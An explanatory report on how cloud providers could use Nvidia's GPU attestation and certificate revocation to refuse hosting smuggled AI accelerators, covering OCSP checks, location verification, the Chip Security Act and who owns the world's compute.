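# Cloud providers refusing to host revoked AI accelerators

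## What a revoked accelerator is, and who might refuse to host it

An AI accelerator, also called a GPU, is a chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or B300, designed for the heavy arithmetic that AI requires. The United States restricts exports of the fastest accelerators, mainly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls, but smugglers get around them. A *diverted chip* is one that has reached a place, owner or use that the export rules forbid.

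Recent accelerators carry a cryptographic identity that the manufacturer certifies and can later revoke. If a manufacturer revoked the identities of diverted chips, cloud providers could check each chip before using it and refuse to host the revoked ones. The components of this illustrative scheme exist, but nobody appears to have combined them to counter smuggling.

### The certificate and its revocation

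A chip's identity begins at manufacture. Each chip holds a secret key, a long random number that stays inside the silicon, and has a matching public key. Only the chip can produce its signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. The maker then signs a *device identity certificate*, which states that this particular key belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia calls its system of these certificates Nvidia Device Identity Services. It has a root certificate with two levels of intermediate certificates below it. Each level signs the next, so a checker who trusts the root can follow the signatures down to a single GPU.

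The certificate is used in a process called *attestation*. A checker sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it along with a description of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The checker then tests the signature against the certificate. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier answer fails. Attestation shows which chip is responding and what firmware it runs, but not who owns the chip or how it got there. A smuggled H100 therefore passes, because it is still a genuine H100.

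*Revocation* is the issuer's public declaration that nobody should trust a certificate any longer, usually because a secret key has leaked or may have leaked. Nvidia's identity site fits that pattern, as the only entry in its "Issue Reporting" menu is "Report Compromise". When an accelerator is diverted, however, its key is still safe and its certificate is still true, so a maker that revoked over smuggling would be using a security tool to enforce trade law.

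A revocation can include a reason. The internet standard for certificates has a reason code for "privilege withdrawn", and Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields that an attestation can return, includes one for the revocation reason. Without the reason, a cloud provider could not tell a smuggled chip from one whose key a thief had copied, and only the chip with the copied key endangers the tenant's data.

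No maker is known to have publicly revoked a certificate because a chip was diverted, but this is weak evidence that no maker has ever revoked one for that reason. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a live status service that takes queries about particular certificates, so Nvidia could revoke one without announcing it.

A revoked chip still works, because revocation changes a record on the issuer's server and sends nothing to the chip. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who find a revoked GPU certificate to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. The people with most reason to care today are users of confidential computing, a mode in which the chip shields a tenant's data even from the cloud operator. They run attestation before they send anything secret, and can withhold their data if the certificate has been revoked. Ordinary work doesn't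 need this check. Revocation therefore has an effect only when someone checks the certificate and refuses to proceed.

This separates revocation from a kill switch, a means of turning a chip off from afar, which Nvidia has loudly promised never to build. The owner of a revoked chip can run it in a private server room for as long as the hardware lasts. (An owner with no server room, whom every data center turned away, might not feel the difference.)

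### Four kinds of host

Hosting a chip can mean renting it out or housing it for somebody else. What a company can refuse depends on whether it controls the chips, the building or the customer's account.

A *hyperscaler* is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It generally owns the accelerators, owns the building or leases it long-term, and bills the *tenant*, the customer who runs work on the rented chips. It can therefore pull a revoked chip out of service without asking anyone.

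A *neocloud* is a smaller company whose main business is renting out accelerators. It has the chips and the customer accounts, but often keeps its machines in another company's building. It also depends heavily on the chipmaker's goodwill. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia wants to see a neocloud's customers and their needs before it allocates any chips, and that it can reclaim chips if a data center falls behind schedule. A chipmaker with that much leverage could make revocation checks a condition of supply without needing a law. But the leverage is weakest where it would be most useful, over neoclouds that buy smuggled chips, because they don't rely on the chipmaker's allocations.

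A *capacity reseller*, such as an online marketplace, rents out computing power on chips it does not own. It controls the customer's account and its own listings, so it can delist a suspect machine. But it can only learn that a machine is suspect if the owner lets it send a challenge to the chip.

*Colocation* means renting space, power and cooling for hardware that the customer owns. The landlord controls the building but not the servers. It could end the lease or cut the power, which is a more drastic refusal than any reseller can make. But it ordinarily has no login on its customers' machines, so it cannot run attestation itself and would have to require the owner, in the lease, to supply the proof.

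A diverted server can easily have a landlord, an owner and a reseller at once, and each could assume that another had checked it.

### Refusing a chip and refusing a customer

Cloud companies already have reasons to check who their customers are. A *know-your-customer (KYC) duty* requires a business to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, under some rules, how it will use the service. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence before an overseas data center supplies more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China. Checking the chip is a separate step that catches different cases. The examples in this table are invented.

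| | Permitted customer | Restricted customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean chip** | A Dutch university rents H100s that a neocloud bought from an authorized dealer. Both checks pass. | A Chinese AI company, behind a front company, rents lawfully exported chips in Malaysia without the licence that the deal requires. Only a customer check can catch it. |
| **Revoked chip** | A Brazilian start-up rents servers on an online marketplace. The servers had vanished on the way to their licensed buyer. Only a chip check can catch it. | A Chinese AI company rents smuggled chips in a data center that a shell company runs. Either check can catch it, if the host runs one. |

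The Brazilian start-up has done nothing wrong and probably doesn't know where the servers came from, so even thorough KYC checks on it would not reveal the problem. In the Malaysian case, the hardware is at the location listed in its paperwork, so the chip's certificate is valid and attestation would give no warning.

A customer turned away by one cloud can try another, and the machine stays available to other renters, whereas refusing a chip withdraws it from all of that host's tenants, including legitimate ones. Two checks cover the cell with a revoked chip and a restricted customer, but a shell company that bought smuggled chips to serve a forbidden customer is very unlikely to run either. The table leaves out companies that use smuggled chips in their own buildings, because they have no host.

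### Where a finding of diversion could come from

Before a maker could revoke anything, somebody would have to discover that a chip had gone astray, and which chip it was.

Customs seizures and criminal cases give the firmest findings. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a Singapore case in which the authorities charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips on their way to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It also quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, on how the trade usually works. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them on to China, and then the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Relabelling doesn't change the key in the silicon, so a list of revoked certificates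 would still identify relabelled chips. Drawing up the list is harder, because a court may establish that a shipment went to China without establishing which chips were in it. Somebody would then have to match the shipment to the maker's sales records by serial number.

The trade's existence is no longer disputed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Its size is less certain. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy piece, puts it at 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

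A registry would be another source. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS paper, suggests pairing location checks with a centralized chip registry, which remains a proposal. Such a registry could list each controlled chip with its owner and approved site. By itself it would contain only what owners chose to report, and a smuggler would report falsely. It becomes useful when its entries can be checked against a second observation. For example, if a cloud provider in one country attested a chip that the registry placed in another, the mismatch would be grounds for an inquiry.

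Location verification could supply that second observation. The method that the IAPS paper finds most promising relies on delay. A "landmark" server at a known site sends a challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

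where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose that the landmark stands in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 750 kilometers. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometers away, and a chip there could not reply in under about 17 milliseconds however good its connection. The signature matters as much as the stopwatch, because without it a smuggler could leave some other machine in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place.

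A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply proves very little, since network congestion could also cause it. No reply proves even less, since the chip may be in Shenzhen or in a secure facility with no outside connection. If a maker revoked certificates whenever a chip didn't reply, it would catch smugglers who disconnect their chips, but also some innocent customers. It could instead wait for positive proof of smuggling, but this method would rarely provide it.

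The precision of location verification is a smaller worry. The Center for AI Safety gives a margin of about 50 miles, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Either margin is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but too large to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies across a narrow strait.

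The published cost estimates are hard to reconcile. The IAPS paper puts the cost of setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. Transformer, also drawing on IAPS, reports that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The estimates may assume networks of different sizes. Even the highest is far below the value of the smuggling trade, which is in the billions of dollars.

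Some of this is already moving into practice. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool, to help combat smuggling, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges location from server telemetry and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is fewer than the Center for AI Safety's estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024 alone, and it includes only machines whose operators agreed to run the software. Using the tool's findings to revoke certificates would be a further step, which is still hypothetical.

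### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a reliable way to check whether chips abroad have been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require such a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip abroad within one year of enactment. The original bill allowed 180 days.

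The mechanism does not have to involve location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (written assurances, not cryptographic ones) and pings from the chip. The choice matters a good deal for revocation because the methods differ in whether they identify individual chips. A signed ping identifies one chip, and an inspection can too if the inspector records serial numbers, but a company's assurance about its whole stock identifies none. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a sound practical objection to the inspections. The bill calls them "periodic", and an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move the evidence first.

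In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, described the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says people at Nvidia told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, so his account alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, a tool that uses signal delay, is better evidence that tracking is feasible.

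The Act would produce only findings. In the Center for AI Safety's account of an earlier version, companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The same account quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The account mentions neither revocation nor any duty on a cloud provider to refuse a chip. But a chipmaker that gathered such evidence would also be the company that issues the certificates, so revocation would be a short step from a finding if the maker or a regulator wanted it.

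As of early December 2026 the Act was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures on China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval needed. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on 7 December that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package. The House text of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was an unnumbered draft on 8 December. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects were good. If the final law kept the March version's one-year deadline, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

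No law in force appears to require a cloud company to check whether a chip is revoked before renting it out. The November 2026 rule concerns the customer, and the Chip Security Act, if it passes, will concern where exported chips are. A cloud company that checked the certificates of its own accelerators would do so by choice or because its supplier insisted.

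## How a provider would check a chip before renting it out

A provider could already check many of its chips through the online status service that Nvidia has run for the H100 since July 2023. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the company added NVSwitches, which connect GPUs inside a server, a year later. Using the service to keep smuggled chips out of a rental fleet is still hypothetical.

### From challenge to decision

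A developer outlined the usual order of an attestation in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. With the provider's decision added at the end, the steps are:

1. The provider's checking software sends the chip a new random number, called a *nonce*. Nvidia's nonces are 32 bytes long.
2. The chip returns a signed report that contains the nonce and a set of *measurements*, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and configuration.
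3. The software fetches the chip's certificates and follows the signatures up to Nvidia's root. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide requires exactly five certificates in this chain.
4. The software asks Nvidia's server whether the certificates in the chain are still good. It does so through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way of asking an issuer about a particular certificate.
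5. The software compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware and drivers.
6. The provider admits the chip to its rental pool or refuses it.

The fourth step is the one that would catch a revoked chip. Comparing the measurements protects against altered firmware. It doesn't directly detect smuggling, but a provider has little reason to trust anything else it learns from a chip with altered firmware.

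A provider can send the chip's report to Nvidia, whose remote service makes the comparisons and returns a signed pass or fail. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes how the provider can instead make the comparisons on its own machines, though the certificate status and reference values still come from Nvidia. Intel's attestation service normally forwards GPU reports to Nvidia (Intel, 2026), and Google Cloud has an interface that accepts them. The provider can therefore choose who checks the report, but Nvidia is the only source for whether a chip is revoked.

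The provider also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes hardware security standards, warns that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs cannot run any work until the operator marks them as "ready" after a successful attestation, according to Nvidia's guide to its attestation software. The security firm CENSUS had to repeat this step after every reboot when it tested H100s on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Ordinary mode has no such requirement, so the provider's own scheduling software, which assigns jobs to machines, would have to exclude any chip that failed attestation.

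### Good, revoked or unknown

The server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. Nexus Group, which makes certificate software, says that "revoked" can be permanent or temporary, and that "unknown" means the server cannot answer, perhaps because it doesn't recognize the issuer or has no revocation data. The server signs its answers, so a provider can keep one as proof of what Nvidia's records showed at the time.

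Answers also go out of date. In the example in Nvidia's API documentation, the server returned "good" at 05:56 on 11 September 2024 and listed the next update for exactly 24 hours later. That certificate belongs to a set of firmware reference values, not to a chip, so the interval for chips may differ. According to Nvidia's *OCSP Client*, the company's software can store an answer and reuse it until the next update is due.

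Reusing answers delays the discovery of a revocation. Suppose a provider checks each chip once a day, and Nvidia revokes a chip's certificate just after sending a "good" answer. The provider might reuse that answer almost 24 hours later and not ask again until the next day, so the chip could stay in service for nearly 48 hours. Putting a nonce in the status query itself makes the server produce a new answer, which cuts the longest delay to about 24 hours. Nvidia's *Evidence Policy* requires a matching nonce by default but lets operators drop it for speed. The extra day hardly matters if someone smuggled the chip months ago, but it might matter if a thief has just copied the chip's secret key.

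The provider sees the attestation's findings as a list of *claims*. Version 3 of Nvidia's claims format separately lists a certificate's expiry date, its status, the server's answer and the reason for any revocation. Version 2 combines most of these into a single true-or-false value, so a provider still using it would see that a certificate had failed, but not whether it had expired or Nvidia had revoked it, or why.

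A certificate revoked with the reason "hold" is suspended, and the issuer can later restore it. Nvidia uses holds to mark early-access drivers and firmware, so its attestation claims include a warning when the reason is a hold. Operators who want to run that software can change a setting, listed in Nvidia's *Attestation SDK APIs*, so that attestation passes anyway.

A hold would suit a chip under investigation for smuggling, since Nvidia could lift it if the owner turned out to be innocent. But the existing setting is meant for software certificates, and it isn't clear how every version of the checking software would treat a hold on a chip's own certificate. Before using holds this way, Nvidia would have to make sure that a provider that allows early-access drivers doesn't also let in suspended chips.

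### When to check

The best time for a first check is on delivery, before the provider has paid, while it can still return the server and reach the seller. A clean result is only weak evidence that the chip will stay off the revoked list, because investigators may take months to trace a shipment.

A second check when the server joins the rental pool would catch boards swapped in the warehouse or during a repair. The start of each tenancy is another convenient time, because the machine is idle and the provider is probably resetting it anyway. To catch late revocations, though, a provider needs a regular check that doesn't depend on when tenants come and go. Nvidia said at launch that Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool, runs integrity checks daily or on demand.

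A provider can check a chip daily without disturbing the tenant. Once it has attested the chip and recorded its certificates, it can ask Nvidia whether those certificates have been revoked, without contacting the chip. It needs to attest the chip again only when the hardware may have changed. A reasonable routine would be a full attestation on delivery and after every repair, with a daily status query in between.

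The number of queries is small. If a provider has *N* chips and sends *k* queries per chip each day, the average load in queries per second is

*q* = *N* × *k* / 86,400,

because a day has 86,400 seconds. For 100,000 chips and one query each, that is about 1.2 queries a second. With a separate query for each of the five certificates in the chain, it is about 5.8.

Ten million chips with five queries a day each would produce fewer than 600 queries a second. The actual load would be lower, because the software trusts the root from the start and doesn't need to query it, and thousands of chips share the same intermediate certificates, so one stored answer can serve all of them. By comparison, Let's Encrypt's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) reports that the non-profit, which issues free certificates to websites, handled more than 140,000 status requests a second at its busiest in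 2025.

If all 100,000 machines sent their five queries in the first minute after midnight, the server would receive more than 8,000 queries a second, so a provider should spread its checks over the day.

The license may cost more than the computing. Nvidia (2026) requires a paid license for commercial use of its confidential computing software, including the attestation services, under terms last revised in September. The license includes a service-level agreement and requires the customer to keep usage records for at least three years after the subscription ends. Intel warns that without an access key, Nvidia does not guarantee availability and may limit the number of requests. Fleet Intelligence is free, but its attestation works only on newer chips.

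### When the service gives no clear answer

The status server will sometimes be down or return "unknown". A provider can then *fail open*, treating the chip as good until the server reports otherwise, or *fail closed*, treating it as bad until the server confirms that it is good. Nvidia's software fails closed by default because its standard policy accepts only "good". Its remote service returns different error codes for a failed query, a revoked certificate and an unknown one, so a provider can write its own rule for each.

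Web browsers have faced this choice for decades, because websites also have certificates that their issuers can revoke. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls the two policies "soft fail" and "hard fail" and favors hard fail where possible, but browsers have generally chosen soft fail. An older Mozilla post reports that live checks timed out about 15% of the time and took about 350 milliseconds even when they worked. A browser using hard fail would have blocked a large share of the web for no good reason.

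But failing open defeated much of the purpose of checking. An attacker who can intercept a connection to a bank can usually also block the status query, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Chrome turned off live checks by default in 2012, according to *How's Mozilla CRLite Going Now* (zhullyb, 2025). The same post describes Must-Staple, a stricter rule that few sites used. It required a website to send a recent signed status response with each connection or be refused.

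An attacker on the network may want to block a browser's revocation check, but an honest cloud provider that has unknowingly bought smuggled chips has no attacker between it and Nvidia. It could therefore accept chips for a while when the check gets no answer, with little risk. A dishonest provider would not run the check. Accepting unanswered checks matters more if a law or a supply contract makes the check compulsory, because a provider could then block its own queries and blame the network.

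Failing closed is riskier for a cloud than for a browser. One outage at Nvidia could stop every provider that relied on the service. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose $200,000 per hour of downtime. The service would also be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to disable much of the world's AI computing.

A provider can use different policies for different chips. It loses little by making a new server wait in the warehouse, but switching off a server in use interrupts somebody's work. The rules in this table are illustrative.

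| Answer | New chip | Chip already in service |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Admit it | Keep it |
| **Revoked** | Refuse it and keep the evidence | Quarantine it |
| **Unknown** | Keep it out of the pool and ask Nvidia why | Keep it for a few days while Nvidia investigates |
| **No answer** | Try again later | Keep it until its last "good" answer is seven days old |

The seven-day limit prevents a provider from avoiding the check indefinitely by blocking its own queries. The provider can claim an outage for a week, but after that it needs a recent answer signed by Nvidia, which it cannot forge. A week would be too long if the concern were a stolen key, so providers of confidential computing would need a much shorter limit.

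An "unknown" reply is more suspicious than no reply if the chip was "good" yesterday, because something in Nvidia's records must have changed. For a brand-new chip, "unknown" may only mean that Nvidia hasn't added it to its records yet.

### What has replaced live checks on the web

Browsers have since moved away from OCSP. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make OCSP optional and to require issuers to publish lists of revoked certificates, as Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* recounts. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service two years later. It cited privacy, since each query tells the issuer which website somebody is visiting, and the considerable resources needed to run the service.

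Firefox now downloads revocation data in advance. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed record of revoked website certificates that the browser stores and checks on the user's computer. According to Mozilla, the record covers all revocations and takes about 300 kilobytes a day to keep current. The browser doesn't have to contact the certificate's issuer when it connects to a site, so an attacker has no query to block.

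A list would work even better for chips, because there are so few of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. The longest certificate serial number in Nvidia's OCSP example is 16 bytes, so a plain list of 140,000 such numbers would be about 2.2 megabytes. Nvidia could sign the list each day and send it to every provider. Providers could then keep checking chips during an outage, and the decision would be how old a list they may use instead of whether to "fail open or fail closed".

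Nvidia does not appear to publish such a list for its GPUs. The nearest thing is Trust Outpost, software that keeps a local copy of status answers and firmware reference values for very large fleets and for sites with no internet connection. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

A list is also less useful than live queries for finding smuggled chips. Nvidia's terms allow it to collect a customer's IP address along with the certificates that identify each GPU, so a live query can show roughly where a particular chip is. A chip sold to a company in Malaysia but queried from an address in Shenzhen would be worth investigating. The terms permit this collection to provide the service and for "security, debugging and troubleshooting purposes", and don't mention export enforcement. A provider that downloaded a list wouldn't reveal where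 any particular chip was, which makes a list more attractive to honest providers with secretive customers.

The web's other approach is to let certificates expire quickly, so that an issuer can decline to renew a certificate and has little need to revoke it. Let's Encrypt planned to offer certificates that last six days, and the maximum lifetime for public websites' certificates is due to fall to 47 days by 2029, as a contributor to the forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP* points out.

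In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the chips' certificates expire on 31 December 9999, while those for the firmware and driver references expire in 2027. A chip's identity will in effect never expire, so revocation is the only way to withdraw it. A manufacturer could in principle issue monthly certificates and renew them only for chips in good standing. But chips at sites with no outside connection would fail the check because they couldn't get renewals, and owners would have good reason to see this as a step toward the kill switch that Nvidia has promised not to build.

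### Which chips can answer a challenge

Attestation grew out of confidential computing, and on the H100 and related chips it still depends on confidential computing mode. The table shows what each chip family supports.

| Chips | In confidential mode | In ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia Ampere** (A100) | Doubtful | No |
| **Nvidia Hopper** (H100, H200) | Yes | Not through Fleet Intelligence |
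| **Nvidia Blackwell** (B200) | Yes | Yes |
| **Nvidia Vera Rubin** | Planned as of May 2026 | Yes |
| **AMD Instinct** | Varies by model | No public status service known |
| **Google TPU** | Google controls the check | Google controls the check |

Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about whether Ampere chips can be attested. The claims format names Ampere as an accepted architecture, but the release notes for the status service mention no GPU other than the H100. Red Hat (2026), a software company, lists only Hopper and Blackwell as supporting confidential computing, with Rubin to follow. A provider should not count on attesting an A100, which is an Ampere chip.

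Hopper GPUs are difficult to check in practice. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence monitors them without attestation. Corelib, Nvidia's tool for collecting signed reports outside confidential mode, supports only Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Introduction*. To attest an H100, a provider must put it in confidential mode and connect it to a protected virtual machine, which requires a suitable Intel or AMD processor in the same server.

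That mode has restrictions that many tenants would dislike. Nvidia's release notes for Hopper limit one version to a single GPU per virtual machine. Another version gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs, but works only on certain air-cooled servers. CENSUS also found that it could not divide an H100 into smaller slices in this mode, as clouds often do for customers who don't need a whole chip.

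A provider could avoid most of these restrictions by using confidential mode only for the check. It would attest the H100 when the server arrived, record the certificates, and restart the machine in ordinary mode before any tenant used it. The daily status queries would then work as they do for newer chips. This takes more work than installing Fleet Intelligence, but a provider with the right processors would mostly need to write some scripts.

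AMD, the second-largest seller of AI accelerators, builds identity and secure-startup features into its recent Instinct chips. It does not appear to run a public status service like Nvidia's, so a provider would have to ask AMD directly whether a chip had been revoked.

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has mostly kept them in its own data centers and rented them out. The company that would certify a TPU is therefore usually also the one that would refuse to host it. This makes smuggling harder, but it also makes it hard for anyone outside Google to confirm the result of the check. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that as cloud companies make more of their own chips, customers can at least check a machine's serial number against the one they were promised.

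Providers can use serial numbers to check chips that cannot prove their identity with a signature, such as older accelerators and the gaming cards that some small clouds rent out. A manufacturer or a government could circulate a list of the serial numbers of missing chips, and a provider could compare it with its inventory in an afternoon. However, no secret protects a serial number, so a smuggler can replace the label, and a tampered board or altered software can report a false number. A match is good reason to investigate, but finding no match provides much less assurance than a signed answer from the chip.

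Even the signed answer requires trust in Nvidia. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how Hopper's attestation works from scattered sources, because Nvidia has not published a full specification. CENSUS found that the main steps worked correctly, but that outsiders could not independently verify some of the firmware they depend on. This is a modest weakness for catching smuggled chips, since Nvidia has little to gain by falsely certifying a chip. It is a bigger problem if a provider believes a revocation is wrong, because the provider would have no independent way to test it.

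### What to do about a revoked chip

If the status server returns "revoked" for a chip that a tenant is using, the provider should repeat the query and identify which certificate in the chain failed before doing anything to the machine. If Nvidia had revoked an intermediate certificate, every chip below it would fail the check at the same time, including chips with no record of problems. When a thousand chips fail at once, the provider should therefore call Nvidia rather than evict the tenants.

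The provider should also confirm that a failed attestation is due to a revocation. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and some older drivers don't recognize the change, so a sound chip fails attestation until the operator updates the driver. A provider that refused every chip with an overall result of "fail" would reject lawful hardware. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single bad signal can lead to equipment worth millions of dollars being wrongly condemned. To detect diversion, the provider should look at the status of the chip's certificate and the reason for that status.

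Once the revocation is confirmed, the provider can quarantine the server by sending it no new jobs. A training job regularly saves its progress, so the provider can usually move it at the next save with little loss. The provider can move work that answers users' requests to another machine within minutes. Very large clusters are harder to handle, because they have few spare parts and one missing server can delay the rest. The chips in a server were probably bought together, so the provider should check the neighboring GPUs next, then everything else on the same invoice.

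How quickly the provider must act depends on why Nvidia revoked the certificate. If the key has leaked, someone may be able to impersonate the chip and receive a tenant's confidential data, so the provider should warn the tenant and stop the job at once. If the chip was smuggled but its key is safe, the provider can take a day or two to move tenants off it in an orderly way, but not much longer, because knowingly keeping a smuggled chip in service may bring penalties.

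The provider should also handle the hardware differently in the two cases. Nvidia's standing advice is to stop using a revoked GPU and obtain a replacement, which suits a security fault. But returning a smuggled chip to the seller would hand the evidence back to a possible smuggler, who could then sell it to a less careful buyer. The provider should keep the chip, switched off and labelled, with the purchase contract and shipping papers. It should also save the nonce, the chip's signed report and the server's signed answer. Together, these three records are strong evidence that the provider had access to that particular chip and that Nvidia had revoked its certificate by a certain date.

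The provider then has to decide whom to tell, and in what order. Tenants need to know that their work is moving, and Nvidia can compare the chip with its sales records. In the United States, the provider would report a suspected diversion to BIS. The seller should probably hear last, because the shell companies in this trade tend to disappear. Nvidia's terms already require any customer that passes stored attestation results to its own users to tell them promptly when Nvidia revokes one.

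All of this assumes the provider can tell a security revocation from a diversion revocation. Both kinds have precedents among ordinary certificates. Palo Alto Networks' *About Revoking Certificates* lists leaked keys and holders who are no longer trusted among the common reasons for revocation. But an ordinary certificate often names its holder, while Nvidia's identifies a chip, regardless of who owns it.

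If Nvidia ever revoked certificates over smuggling, it could use the standard reason codes, with "key compromise" for a leaked key and "privilege withdrawn" for a diverted chip. Software that reads the reason code could then treat the two cases differently. Much of the existing software would not, because Nvidia's default policy rejects any certificate that isn't "good". If a hospital used a diverted chip for confidential work, its system would refuse to send data, just as it would if the key had leaked. A single status field also has no obvious way to record that a chip was smuggled and later compromised.

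Nvidia could instead leave the certificate alone and publish a separate signed list of diverted chips. The certificate would still mean only that the chip is genuine and its key is safe, which is what tenants rely on it for. No software now in use would check the new list, so every provider would have to decide to add it. That disadvantage seems smaller than the harm of teaching operators to ignore a security warning because it might only be about customs paperwork.

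## How many diverted chips a refusal would reach

Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so if they alone checked for revoked certificates, the check would cover most accelerators. It would probably catch very few diverted ones, because most of the known diverted chips went to China, and the companies that run them there have little reason to check with Nvidia for revoked certificates.

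### Who owns the world's accelerators

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group. Its *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, so a B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, counts as 2.5. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google alone at around 25%, about three-quarters of it in Google's own TPUs.

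Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same dataset to ask how much hardware could escape an international agreement on AI. They count 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, lists about 3.2 million accelerators that China either imported lawfully or got from Huawei. Nearly half are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market and which each count as only 0.15 of an H100. The whole list is equivalent to about 1.16 million H100s, close to the paper's figure of 1.12 million for China. The distinction matters for revocation because each physical chip has its own certificate, regardless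 of its speed.

The totals are also a year old, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Owning chips is also different from renting them out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates who bought Nvidia's data-center products in 2025, and the table uses those estimates.

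| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue | What it does with its chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 21% | Rents them out and uses them itself |
| **Meta** | 13% | Uses them itself |
| **Amazon** | 9% | Rents them out and uses them itself |
| **Google** | 9% | Rents them out and uses them itself |
| **Oracle** | 7–8% | Mostly rents them out |
| **Everyone else** | About 40% | Varies |

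Meta has no cloud division, so it has no tenants to protect or hosting to refuse, although it could still check the chips it buys. Epoch AI cannot tell how the other large technology companies divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI labs and their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership data because they rent nearly all their computing power.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of that quarter.

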